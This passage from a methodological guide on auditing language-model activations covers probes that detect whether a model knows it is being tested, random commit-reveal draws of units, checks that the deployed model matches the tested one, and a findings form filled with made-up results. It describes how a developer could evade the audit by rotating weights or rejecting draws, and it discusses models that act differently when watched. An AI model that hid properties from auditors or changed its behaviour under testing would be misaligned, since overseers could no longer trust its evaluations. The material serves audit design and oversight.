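Half of the prompts in each class should be in exam format, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting multiple-choice questions. A student's pasted homework, for example, is ordinary use in exam format. If the probe made no errors on the 600 evaluation prompts, 300 from each class, its false-alarm and miss rates on similar prompts would each be below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

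A developer that knew beforehand which 400 units or mixtures the auditor would receive could rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, moving a property out of them without changing the model's answers. The developer should therefore give the auditor a hash of the weights before the draw. Each party then picks a long random number, sends the other a hash of that number, and reveals the number only after receiving the other's hash. The sum of the two numbers determines the draw, so neither party can control it.

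Allowing redraws would weaken this protection. A developer that knew which 45 units carried a property could reject up to nine draws, raising the chance of getting a sample with none of those units from about 1% to about 9%.

Checking that the tested model is the deployed one is harder. The receipt identifies the weights used in the test, but the company's servers may run different ones. If those servers also use confidential hardware, the auditor can compare the hashes of the tested and deployed weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would verify that an evaluation runs on the relevant model without revealing the model's details.

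An auditor who has tested a copy of a model can compare it with the public service by sending both the same prompts. Rounding differences can change the text even when the weights are identical, so the auditor should first run the tested copy on two computer setups to see how often this happens. If 1,000 comparisons showed no difference beyond that, the two models could still differ on up to about 0.3% of similar prompts. The comparison would also probably miss a change that only a rare phrase triggers.

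The auditor in this example can't change activations, so the request leaves out questions about mechanism. If the developer allowed interventions, the auditor could ask to add the probe's direction to the residual stream at layer 16 and record how the replies change. Adding a random direction at the same strength would serve as a control.

### A form for the findings

The report on the audit should contain enough for a reader to work out what the auditor could have missed. Here is a completed form with made-up results:

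| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Released version, with the hash of its weights and the date of the test |
| Coverage | 9.8% of units and 400 mixtures of all units, one of 32 layers, two views of each prompt, 1,000 English prompts |
| Choice of units | Joint random draw after the developer committed to the weights |
| Chance that the sample included a relevant unit | 99% if 45 units carry the property, 64% if 10 do, 10% if one does |
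| Power of the test | A probe that is right 55% of the time would beat guessing in about 78% of such tests |
| Controls | Shuffled labels 51%, classifier using only the text 61%, probe for a property known to be present 88% |
| Limits on access | Developer refused interventions; no redactions important to the conclusions |
| Claim about information | Present: the probe was right on 84% of 600 new prompts (95% interval 81% to 87%) |
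| Claim about geometry | Participation ratio of about 200 on these prompts, corrected for sampling |
| Claim about mechanism | None |

The two entries on detection are separate because a larger test set can't make up for missing units, and more units can't make up for a small test set. The chance of including a relevant unit applies only to the 400 units, not to the mixtures.

The auditor can also measure detection power directly by adding an artificial signal of known strength to half of the recorded activations and training a new probe to find it. Repeating the test with weaker signals and with signals confined to fewer units shows where detection starts to fail. The test requires no further access because the auditor alters only a copy of the data.

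METR provides a useful model for the entry on limits. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and lists which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. This lets readers see that the conclusions depend partly on trust in METR. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, METR could state that no important information was missing except where the report noted it.

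Transluce will publish which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A report on an activation audit should likewise include any refusal to provide the complete layer after a failed probe. If the layer's width is confidential, the auditor can give the share of units but not their number, since the two together would reveal the width.

The form also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. Any change to the model's weights is enough to make a probe result lapse.

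Someone summarising the completed form might write:

> The audit shows that the model knows when it is being tested but does not let this affect its behaviour.

The results support a narrower statement:

> On 600 new prompts, a linear probe on a random tenth of the units after layer 16 distinguished tests from ordinary use with 84% accuracy. A classifier that used only the text reached 61%. The auditors could not change activations, so they did not test whether this information affects the model's behaviour.

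The first version turns a successful probe into a claim about what the model knows, and adds a claim about behaviour that the auditors never measured. The second gives the coverage and the baseline, so a reader can see that the text alone accounts for part of the probe's success.
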